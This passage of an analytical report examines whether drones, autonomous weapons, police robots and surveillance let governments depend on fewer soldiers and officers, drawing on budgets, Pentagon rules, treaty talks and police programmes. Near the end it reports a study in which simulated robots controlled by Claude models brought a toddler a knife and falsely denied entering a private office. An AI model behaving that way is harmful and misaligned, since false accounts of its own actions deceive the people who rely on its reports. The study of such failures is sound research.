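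Officials have described what the money would buy only in broad terms, as "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (the last means supplying troops under attack). Hurst called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests drones and the software for coordinating them, while the services would run many of the programmes. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said research money suited an office that would develop new capabilities within weeks and would not normally buy one item in bulk. The official quoted by Task & Purpose instead emphasised procurement and operations. So large a sum could cover both, but neither account includes the number of machines or of people who would run them.

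In December 2025 the Pentagon published plans for a related programme, the Drone Dominance Program, which aims to spend about $1 billion on more than 300,000 small attack drones by early 2028. Ukraine's procurement agency delivered that many first-person-view (FPV) drones about every six weeks in 2025.

### What Congress has done

About 98% of DAWG's request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Hurst gave three reasons for using it: the Pentagon could take longer to commit the money, the increase was meant to be a one-off, and the technology was changing quickly. But the money required a second bill, worth $350 billion in all, which Congress might never pass.

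By June, Senate appropriators doubted that it would pass, according to Novelly (2026) in *‘A terrible risk’*. That month the House Appropriations Committee released its own defence bill, which gave DAWG the $1 billion requested in the ordinary budget (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (Ripon Advance, 2026, *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill*).

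The November elections made reconciliation even less likely. In *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, McDougall (2026) wrote that the bill was probably no longer an option and that the Democrat expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee was discussing a $1 trillion cap on defence spending. The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, had also said that the full $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller one would have to cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

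In November, Senate appropriators proposed a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time funding request into the regular budget. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG. The summary doesn't make clear whether the $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion in the regular budget request.

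| Stage | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Received, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion |
| House committee's bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill, November 2026 | $3 billion or $4 billion |
| Full-year appropriation, fiscal 2027 | None by early December 2026 |

The Senate committee's figure is only 5% to 7% of the request, but it is 13 to 18 times what DAWG received in 2026. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. If Congress relies on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually extends the previous year's funding, DAWG's budget could stay near its 2026 level for months.

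In the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee objected to one-time money because companies will not build factories unless they expect orders every year. It argued that nobody achieves steady progress by "one-time infusions of cash alone". It also pointed to an earlier reconciliation law, passed in 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the law's defence money. An obligation is a commitment to pay, so even that half may have produced few finished weapons. If Congress had granted DAWG's full request in October 2026, much of the money would probably have remained uncommitted a year later.

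### A command for robots

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. Most existing combatant commands direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, using forces that the Army, Navy and other services train and equip. Hegseth also wants AutoWarCom to have "service-like authorities" so that it could buy its own equipment. Special Operations Command already has such powers.

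The Pentagon had reorganised its drone programmes only three months earlier, when a memo from Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems and defences against them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a new command under a four-star general in its defence authorisation bill, which sets policy and spending limits but provides no money (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the bill a week earlier (Roll Call, 2026, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*), so the chambers would have to agree on a single text.

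A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads it with Max Strasiser, an enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's schedule, dated 30 November, and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to instruct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of that month, and propose a commander to President Trump by 7 January 2027. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

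Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation by law. Under the memo, however, if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could probably set up a headquarters that way by lending it people and existing powers. But he could not appropriate money for it, and Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up funds were supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill. The Senate must also confirm any four-star commander.

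AutoWarCom might rarely direct forces in battle. Its approved mission is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed forces and to bring the services together with industry. Special Operations Command does much the same for commandos, whom regional commanders usually direct once they deploy. A president who distrusted his officers might still like having the robots of every service under one general. His orders would pass through only two people, the defense secretary and that general, before reaching the units, as they do in every other combatant command.

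The plans also spread control in some respects. Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth said he wanted decisions and money closer to frontline units. In context, he seems to have meant decisions about buying and adapting autonomous weapons. If he meant decisions about using them, that would fit Forethought's suggestion of dividing the weapons among junior officers.

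The new career fields suggest that the Pentagon expects to need many people for this work. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the military needs "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters". The Navy had already created a robotics warfare specialist rating, or enlisted trade, in 2024. A permanent trade has schools, instructors and senior sergeants, all of which add to the staffing ratio. Its members may also develop a shared sense of which orders are improper, as members of older military professions have, and short-term contractors would find this harder to do.

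### Are machines replacing American troops?

Congress sets each service's authorised end strength, the number of people the service may have in uniform at the end of the fiscal year. The figures below come from the annual defence authorisation acts and cover active-duty personnel only.

| Fiscal year | All services | Army |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,316,944 | 452,000 |
| 2024 | 1,284,500 | 445,000 |
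| 2025 | 1,276,700 | 442,300 |
| 2026 | 1,302,800 | 454,000 |

The total fell by about 40,000 between 2023 and 2025, the years of Replicator, but a few hundred drones can't have replaced that many people. The services had struggled to recruit. The Army missed its target by about 15,000 in 2022 and 10,000 in 2023, and Congress lowered the authorised numbers towards what the services could fill. When recruiting improved, Congress added 26,100 posts for 2026. Over these four years, the size of the force followed the labour market much more closely than it followed the drone budget.

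The personnel budget has grown too. Congress appropriated about $176 billion for military personnel in fiscal 2024. For 2027, the House committee proposes $204.1 billion and the Senate committee $202.9 billion, and even the lower figure is about 15% above the 2024 level. Most of the increase is higher pay. General raises of 4.5% in 2025, 3.8% in 2026 and a planned 3.6% in 2027 compound to about 12%, and junior enlisted troops received a larger raise in 2025. The budget is therefore weak evidence that the force is growing, but it does not suggest that Congress is cutting troops to pay for robots.

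DAWG's request was nearly as large as the Army's payroll. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft of the bill itself, provides $56.1 billion for the pay, allowances and related costs of active-duty soldiers. If Congress had granted the full request, the Pentagon would have had almost as much for uncrewed systems as for every full-time soldier in the Army. Under the Senate committee's plan, it would instead spend about $33 on service members for every dollar on drones and counter-drone weapons. (The $6.2 billion for drones probably omits some uncrewed systems that the committee funds elsewhere, so the true ratio is a bit lower.)

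Congress is also still buying aircraft with pilots. The House bill includes $6.9 billion for F-35s and $977 million to buy uncrewed jets meant to accompany fighters. Senate appropriators would spend $4.1 billion to add 25 F-35s to the request, more than the $3 billion in additional funding they would give DAWG. Hurst called the combination of crewed and uncrewed aircraft "the future of combat". An uncrewed jet that accompanies a fighter may mean the air force doesn't need a second fighter and pilot, but it still needs the first fighter and its pilot.

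Drones have clearly taken over some Army aviators' work. In 2025 the Army said it would cut about 6,500 of its roughly 30,000 active-duty aviation posts over two years as it moved from helicopters to drones. In 2024 it had cancelled a new scout helicopter, partly because drones were doing a scout's work in Ukraine. But the Army used the posts elsewhere, and its authorised strength rose by 11,700 in 2026.

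Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that a drone guarding a frontline position saves a service member from having to do it, which "allows you to spread your forces and cover more areas". A commander who frees up a soldier this way uses him to cover more ground and does not send him home. Without drones, the Pentagon might have asked for an even larger force in 2026. End strength can't rule that out, since it records only how many people an army has.

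### China, Russia and Europe

Few other governments publish budgets that allow the same comparison. China does not disclose its spending on drones. Defence publications reported in early 2025 that a Chinese state company had received an order for nearly a million small attack drones, for delivery by 2026, but the Chinese government has not confirmed it. The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimates that China's army has about two million active personnel. Xi Jinping announced its last big reduction, of 300,000 people, in 2015, before cheap attack drones mattered much.

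Russia is adding both drones and troops. Vladimir Putin said that the armed forces received about 1.5 million drones in 2024. That September he raised the authorised number of active troops to 1.5 million, the third increase since the invasion of Ukraine. The number had been about one million before the war. If the drone branch reached its reported target of 165,500 people, it would make up about 11% of the authorised force.

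European governments are buying drones while looking for recruits. Britain promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems alongside its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which advised against cutting the army's 73,000 regular soldiers. Germany ordered attack drones from several start-ups in early 2026 and wants to expand its forces from about 184,000 active troops to as many as 260,000 by the mid-2030s. A law in force since January 2026 requires 18-year-old German men to answer a questionnaire about military service, but parliament would have to vote again before the state could compel them to serve.

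Other countries have gone further. Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2023, and Croatia's parliament voted to do so in October 2025. Denmark began drafting women as well as men in 2025. Most of these governments fear Russia and have seen both sides in the Ukraine war run short of infantry despite having millions of drones.

Conscription could make armies harder to use against their own citizens. Conscripts come from the whole population and go home after a few months, and Chenoweth and Stephan found that soldiers' ties to protesters make defections more likely. The effect is unreliable, since conscript armies have fired on crowds many times, including in Beijing in 1989. Still, governments in much of northern and eastern Europe now depend on more of their citizens for defence than they did in 2015.

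### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has separate rules for autonomous weapons, so buying more drones would not by itself shift more decisions to software. Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most of these weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a proposal before formal development begins. Before troops receive the weapon, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy review it again, this time with the under secretary who oversees acquisition.

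They must confirm that the weapon meets several requirements besides the one for human judgment. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions from the operator. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it, and protect it against tampering, and lawyers must review it. The controls must be easy for operators to understand and show clearly what the system is doing.

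Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected need no senior review. This exemption probably covers many of the drones DAWG would buy, including any with terminal guidance. It could become wide in practice, because it also covers groups of targets. An officer who selects the four trucks on his screen has made a decision about each of them. If he could select every truck in a valley, his choice would resemble the orders Ukrainian crews can give to drones in "hunting mode".

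The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The civilian reviewers are all political appointees whom the president can dismiss, and he can also replace the vice chairman. The reviews could catch an unreliable weapon, and officials have an interest in catching one that might attack American troops. The reviews are much weaker protection against a president who wants a weapon for improper purposes. None of the criteria concerns how many people must agree before anyone uses the weapon.

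### The Geneva decision

A treaty might set limits that a president could not rewrite alone. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Two months earlier, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the members would agree.

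The convention's members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thoni, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia was the country that refused it. A majority of states wanted a legally binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block one.

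The decision does not settle whether the rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Thoni said the coming talks should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow with restrictions. That will be difficult because the forum still has no common definition of an autonomous weapon. Løvold warns that even if experts finish a text in two years, opponents could delay its adoption as a binding protocol at a later meeting.

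The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch complained that the technology was moving faster than the talks. The diplomats respond that an agreement without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries most likely to use such weapons. This argument has some merit, but governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention and without either country, and it still led many armies to give up a weapon they had used for decades.

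A strong protocol might still do little to protect people from their own government. The convention applies to armed conflicts and, since a 2001 amendment, expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the drafters widen the scope, a state could accept a ban on autonomous weapons in war and remain free, under that treaty, to use them against crowds at home.

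## Police drones and patrol robots

Governments usually send police against a crowd before they send soldiers, so a ruler who wanted to depend on fewer people would need machines that can do police work. Most police work doesn't involve crowds. The table divides police work into six parts.

| Part of the work | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Cameras, plate readers and drones record, and software searches the footage | Choose whom to look for and act on a match |
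| Responding | Drones reach some emergencies before officers | Choose the call, watch the video and attend most calls in person |
| Searching | Robots and drones look through buildings | Steer the machines, search people and collect evidence |
| Questioning | Software transcribes recordings and drafts reports | Ask the questions and judge the answers |
| Arresting | Drones help to find and follow suspects | Make the arrest |
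| Using force | In rare cases, robots or drones deliver explosives or tear gas | Decide on the attack and trigger it |

### Drones that answer emergency calls

Chula Vista, a Californian city of about 275,000 people, launched the first American drone-as-first-responder programme in 2018. An officer called a teleoperator listens to 911 calls live and can send a drone before a dispatcher has assigned a patrol car. The teleoperator then describes the scene from the drone's video to the officers on their way. In 2019 witnesses reported a man waving a gun, but before any officer reached him, the teleoperator saw him light a cigarette with it and could tell it was a lighter. UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program* reports that the department has a fleet of 46 aircraft.

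The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) announced that its drone programme had passed 25,000 missions on 8 May 2026. Drones arrived first on 17,170 missions (69%) and played a role in 4,138 arrests, all made by officers. On 4,629 missions (18.5%), no patrol officer had to respond.

That last share seems to have fallen over time. An older article in Western City, a magazine for Californian city officials, put it at almost 25%. If the share was the same across the first 10,000 missions, it has been about 14% since then.

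Officers would probably not have responded promptly to some of the 4,629 calls even without the drone. According to GovTech, a trade magazine, the drone was sometimes free when no officer was, and the teleoperator can phone the caller with questions and decide whether to close the call. GovTech analyzed the flight data and found that nearly 12% of dispatches were for a disturbance involving a person, 6% for mental health evaluations and 5% for domestic violence. A drone can't separate a fighting couple, though it may be enough to confirm that a noisy group has left.

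The programme may use more police time than these cancelled visits save. The 4,629 visits over about 90 months come to 1.7 a day. If an officer staffs the drone desk for ten hours a day, each cancelled visit would have to save nearly six hours of officers' time to make up for it, or about three hours for each of two officers. Checking on a loud party doesn't usually take that long. The first pilots were officers on light duty who could not work in the field, so staffing the desk took little time away from patrol. The better argument for the drones is that they help officers know what to expect, as in the case of the cigarette lighter.

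Drones are also faster than patrol cars, though the best-known figure exaggerates the difference. The department reports an average response time of 97 seconds, but only for missions on which the drone arrived first. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives an average of four to five minutes for all the drones' 911 calls and six to nine minutes for officers. The drone figures are hard to reconcile: if 69% of missions averaged 97 seconds and the overall average was four and a half minutes, the remaining missions would have averaged almost 11 minutes. The two sources probably start timing at different moments.

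The programme has also slowed down, from about 360 missions a month between March 2022 and July 2024 to about 230 a month from then until May 2026. Fewer suitable calls, a shortage of pilots or stricter rules about when to fly could each explain the drop. Activity in this programme, the oldest in America, has fallen while Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown.

Newer programmes report or expect similar benefits. Tucson, Arizona, expects its drones to arrive in two to three minutes (FireRescue1, *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls*, 2026). In Oceanside, north of San Diego, a pilot programme halved response times for the most urgent calls (Police1, *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system*, 2026). A company blog post, NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*, claims that drones handled 10% of calls without an officer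 in a Los Angeles trial of 3,000 flights, and 41% in a department it does not name. Departments choose which calls to send drones to, so a high percentage may only mean that they picked easy calls.

### Faster approvals and fewer pilots

American rules normally require a drone pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, so a police department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly one across a city from a desk. Departments used to write their own safety cases, which could take months. In April 2025 the FAA began letting them apply by email with ready-made checklists, and it approved several of the first applications within three days, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. About 87% of applicants choose the simpler of two options, which keeps drones below 200 feet or close above rooftops. The others may fly up to 400 feet if they have equipment to detect and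 avoid other aircraft.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the list of approvals, which shows that more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies received waivers between April 2025 and February 2026. The FAA had granted 976 in the previous seven years, so the monthly rate rose from about 12 to about 100.

A waiver only gives an agency permission to fly, and some of these agencies have not started a programme. Even if each of the 1,000 waivers had gone to a different police force, they would cover less than 6% of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States. Counts of police drone use in general are less consistent. Axios reports that 1,500 police and sheriff's departments had drones in late 2024, while a trade group cited in Police1 gave a figure of more than 8,000 public safety drone programmes by 2023. The larger figure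 includes fire departments and tactical teams that may fly a drone a few times a year.

The number of flights would be a better measure of the task share, and one rough estimate exists. Axon, which sells drone systems to police, told its shareholders that a first-responder drone takes off about every 30 seconds in the United States, or roughly a million times a year. Americans make an estimated 240 million emergency calls a year, so drones fly to fewer than one in 200. If drones everywhere cleared calls at Chula Vista's rate, they would handle fewer than one call in 1,000 without an officer. The share of police calls would be somewhat higher, because many 911 calls need an ambulance or no response at all.

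The number of people required to operate each police drone has fallen much faster than the share of police work done by autonomous systems has risen. When Chula Vista began its drone program, the pilot needed a second person at the launch site to watch the sky (Smart Cities Connect). At the end of 2024, Fort Wayne, Indiana, received permission to fly without such an observer (GovTech's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*). An earlier DroneXL report (2026) lists police in New York, San Francisco, Oklahoma City and Omaha among the agencies permitted to have one pilot operate up to four drones at once. The minimum permitted staffing has dropped from two people per drone to one person for every four drones, not counting mechanics and supervisors.

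Only 14 agencies held waivers letting one pilot fly several drones in March 2026, and the standard approval is still based on one pilot per drone. A pilot flying four drones can watch only one scene closely at a time, while the other drones travel, return or hover.

EFF describes the new waivers as a shift from human-operated drones to autonomous ones. This is true of the flying, since software can take a drone from its rooftop to an address. But in the programmes described here, a person still decides which calls to send a drone to and what the video means, so the decision share remains close to zero.

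### Police headcounts

The number of American police officers has barely changed since Chula Vista's first flight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the country had about 660,000 police and sheriff's patrol officers in 2018 and roughly 650,000 in 2023. Big cities lost a larger share of their officers. New York's force shrank from more than 36,000 officers in 2019 to under 34,000 in 2024. The Police Executive Research Forum, which surveys departments, found that large agencies had over 5% fewer officers at the start of 2024 than in January 2020, while small and medium-sized agencies had more.

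Drones can't have caused much of this loss of officers. Most of it happened between 2020 and 2022, when officers resigned or retired in unusual numbers and departments struggled to recruit, and about half of all drone waivers date from after that. The shortage may instead have led departments to use drones, since a chief with hundreds of vacancies has an obvious reason to buy one. If drones make the vacancies bearable, a city might eventually stop trying to fill them, which would reduce staffing without layoffs.

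So far, cities that buy police drones tend to hire more people too. Chula Vista's voters approved a sales tax in 2018 to pay for more police officers and firefighters. Rocklin, also in California, will spend a state grant on first-responder drones, surveillance equipment and new dispatchers, according to *$2.83M Grant to Help Calif. Police Department Expand Drone Program, Intelligence Center* (2026).

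Budgets can change the size of a police force much faster than technology has. England and Wales had about 144,000 officers in 2010, about 123,000 in 2017 after years of spending cuts, and about 148,000 in 2024 after the government paid for 20,000 more.

### Robots and lethal force

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army veteran, shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated for hours. The police chief, David Brown, decided that an assault would put more officers in danger. His team attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb disposal robot, drove the robot to a wall near Johnson and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was probably the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. A grand jury later declined to indict any officer.

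Officers steered the robot and set off the explosive, so none of the decisions were automated. Using the robot reduced the number of people who had to risk their lives. An assault would have required a squad willing to run at a man with a rifle, whereas this attack needed only a chief, a few explosives specialists and someone to drive. The department had owned the robot for years and improvised the weapon that night.

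San Francisco tried to set rules for police robots that kill before using any. A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from elected officials for military-style equipment, including drones and robots, and to report on its use each year. In 2022 San Francisco's police proposed a policy that would let robots kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was adequate. They said they had no plan to arm robots with guns but might use them to carry explosives. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, on the condition that a few senior officers authorise each use.

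Supporters had cases like Dallas in mind, and it is hard to argue that officers should die to avoid using a robot to kill a gunman. Opponents feared that police would use a safe and easy method more often, and against people who posed less of a threat. After a week of protests and national attention, the board reversed its decision and banned lethal use for the time being. The police could still have attached a bomb to one of the same robots in an afternoon, so the ban works only as long as officers obey it.

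Public criticism has stopped other plans too. In June 2022 Axon announced that it would develop a drone armed with a Taser to stop school shootings. Nine of the 12 members of its AI ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project. But in February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Because gas needs no precise aim, cheap machines can already disperse a crowd from the air if the police accept that anyone in the area may be hurt.

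Robots that search buildings have attracted less opposition. In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent a four-legged robot into a house where a man with a rifle had barricaded himself. The robot found him in the basement, and he shot it. Without the robot, the police might have sent an officer or a dog down the stairs.

New York's best-known patrol robot, the K5, did much less. Mayor Eric Adams presented it in September 2023 to patrol the Times Square subway station from midnight to six in the morning. It was a wheeled machine of about 180 kilograms with cameras and no arms. Adams said it cost about $9 an hour, less than the minimum wage. A police officer accompanied it on its rounds, so each robot shift also required a human shift. It also could not use the station's stairs. The police had withdrawn it by February 2024.

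### Patrol robots in China

Chinese police have shown off many more robots, and state media cover them enthusiastically, but telling which ones do regular work takes some care. A robot is doing regular work if it repeats the same rounds for months, but one that appears with a film crew and several officers may be there for publicity.

Wheeled patrol robots come closest to routine use. AnBot, which a Chinese military university helped develop, began patrolling Shenzhen's airport in 2016, and a similar machine appeared at a railway station in Zhengzhou the next year. The robots film passengers, compare faces with watchlists and play recorded announcements. AnBot also carried an electric shock device that a remote operator could trigger. These machines mainly add mobile cameras to places that already have hundreds of fixed ones, so they probably replace few officers.

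Traffic robots are a newer experiment. In December 2025, police in Hangzhou stationed one at a junction, where it made hand signals in time with the traffic lights and told riders to wear helmets. Such robots could become routine, and they do a task that human officers perform in many Chinese cities. However, a traffic light, a camera and a loudspeaker can separately do most of the robot's useful work.

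Police have used humanoids and other unusual robots mostly for demonstrations. In late 2024, police in Wenzhou patrolled alongside a large rolling sphere that its makers said could chase suspects and fire nets. In early 2025, videos showed a small humanoid made by EngineAI walking beside officers in Shenzhen and waving to passers-by. There is no good evidence that either robot has arrested anyone.

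No national count of Chinese police robots is public. Official figures for the number of police officers are rare and rounded, and have stayed at about two million for years. They leave out a very large number of auxiliary police, who earn less and have fewer powers, so even a sharp change in how much labour China's police use could go unnoticed.

### Could a robot make an arrest?

An arrest is physically difficult because an officer has to get close to a person who may resist, catch a moving wrist, handcuff it without breaking it, search the person's clothing and put them in a car. Robots with some of these skills improved quickly in 2026.

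In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it can control a humanoid's whole body, including stepping, squatting and bending in cluttered spaces. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid took metal car parts from bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding in 96% of its attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The parts were brackets. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the trial took place at working factories in Hungary and Germany and that Google did not disclose how long the task took or how many times the robot tried it.

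A 4% failure rate may be acceptable for a robot handling brackets, since someone can pick up the ones it drops. American police make roughly seven million arrests a year, so the same rate would mean 280,000 failures, some of them involving broken bones. Arrests are also harder than handling brackets because people can resist.

A second test shows more clearly which skills are missing. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) let general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and then attempted it in ten new settings. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into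 a washing machine. Restraining a struggling person, as police sometimes must, is much harder than handling loose clothing.

Real robots are also slow. The best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with physical robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Progress sped up sharply in the autumn, according to the same report. If the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of those tasks, in about three minutes each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster forecast deserves caution because it extrapolates from three months of data, but conclusions drawn in December 2026 about what robots can't do may soon be out of date.

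Better dexterity would not solve the problem of judgement. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first through written questions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but much less well when controlling the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. One model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Another denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not everyday rates. Still, police officers enter private rooms and later testify about it, and a court could not rely on a machine that often gave false accounts of where it had been.

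A robot may not need skilled hands to arrest someone who surrenders. The Russian soldiers who surrendered to an armed robot near Lyman complied without being touched. Police could use the same method with a robot that orders a suspect to walk to a van, as long as he believes something worse will happen if he runs. It would work best on a lone, frightened person. A crowd can refuse to obey, and two people could carry off the humanoid in Artificial Analysis's test, which weighs about 35 kilograms.

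Heavy machines can therefore hold a line against a crowd more easily than humanoids can. With today's technology, a remotely operated vehicle with a water cannon or tear gas could block a street while its operators stayed out of range of thrown stones. Clearing a square without killing people, and then detaining hundreds of them, would still require officers.

### Surveillance as a multiplier

Machines can also reduce a ruler's dependence on police without replacing officers, an effect that a count of replaced officers does not include. Surveillance may let the same officers control more people, because they no longer waste time searching for their targets.

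Suppose 200 people are organising protests in a city of a million, and the government has 100 officers to stop them. If each officer checks 50 people a day at random, together they check 5,000 and come across an average of one organiser a day, whom they may not recognise. If software instead combines phone records, cameras and messages into a list of the organisers and their locations, the officers can form 25 teams of four, each making two arrests a night, and imprison all 200 organisers in four nights. The software does not replace any of the officers. If arresting the 20 most important organisers would be enough, five teams could do it in two nights, and the ruler would need only 20 willing officers.

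The task also becomes easier for officers to accept. Facing a crowd, they would see thousands of people, perhaps including neighbours, and know that everyone was watching. Instead, they take one stranger, whom a computer has listed as dangerous, from a flat at night. Because the crowd would never form, the pressures that produce defections in Chenoweth and Stephan's data would hardly arise.

Police already have many of the tools for drone surveillance. EFF reports that Flock Safety quietly added licence plate readers to its police drones, and that leaked footage from San Francisco showed that a drone could watch people for minutes without their noticing. Chula Vista's police department rules out general surveillance and publishes a map of every flight so that residents can check, though the technology doesn't require either safeguard.

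Iran has partly tested whether cameras can replace police patrols. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022, months of protest made street patrols against unveiled women politically dangerous. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras instead. When a camera recorded an unveiled woman in a car, they sent the car's owner a text message, and they impounded some of the cars. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that the authorities were also using drones and an app for reporting number plates. These tools let the state punish women without an officer confronting them in the street. The surveillance reduced the need for patrols, but many women kept going out with their hair uncovered.

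In Xinjiang, the region of western China where the state has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, intensive surveillance required more staff. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertised security jobs there in the year to July 2017, far more than in earlier years. Many of the recruits worked at small police posts a few hundred metres apart, checking phones and identity cards. The surveillance software also created work for them, because someone had to find, question and transport the people it flagged. According to a leaked official bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and criminally detained another 706.

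Wider research on China also suggests that surveillance strengthens repression without making it cheaper. In "To Repress or to Co-opt?" (2021), Xu Xu found that digital surveillance was associated with more spending on public security and more arrests of activists at the county level. Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in "AI-tocracy" (2023) that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. If both are right, a government gets more control from each officer and uses the gain to control more people. The Pentagon similarly used the time that Maven saved to strike more targets.

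Two million officers would give China about 140 per 100,000 people, against roughly 210 in the United States, but the Chinese figure omits the auxiliaries, the paramilitary People's Armed Police and the neighbourhood workers who report on residents. The lower figure is therefore not clear evidence that better surveillance reduces the number of officers needed.

Older police states needed many people just to watch their populations. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 100,000 informants. Software could now do much of their listening and filing. Yet the Stasi knew the Leipzig opposition well and had arrested many of its members in the weeks before 9 October. Once 70,000 people were in the streets, a better list of names would not have helped the local commanders decide whether to order their men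 to attack.

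## Automated borders in the United States, Korea and Israel

Border guards spend most of each shift watching while nothing happens, and machines are good at this kind of work. The United States, South Korea and Israel have put automated sensors along their borders, and South Korea and Israel have also tried guns. The United States wanted to watch more land than its agents can patrol, South Korea is running short of young men, and Israel wanted to use its soldiers elsewhere.

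### How an American tower reports a crossing

An autonomous surveillance tower is an unarmed mast with a radar and cameras. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, described how it works in a 2020 announcement summarised by the trade publication Construction Dive. The radar scans the surrounding land for movement. When it detects some, the tower turns a camera towards it, and software labels what is in the picture, for example as a person or a vehicle. The tower then alerts Border Patrol agents, who look at the image and decide what it shows and whether that is a threat.

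Older towers only send video, so someone has to watch it. Border Patrol officials told auditors that this is why they like the oldest camera systems least, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit of the Canadian border. An autonomous tower therefore replaces the person who watches the video, but an agent still has to drive out to stop, question or detain anyone.

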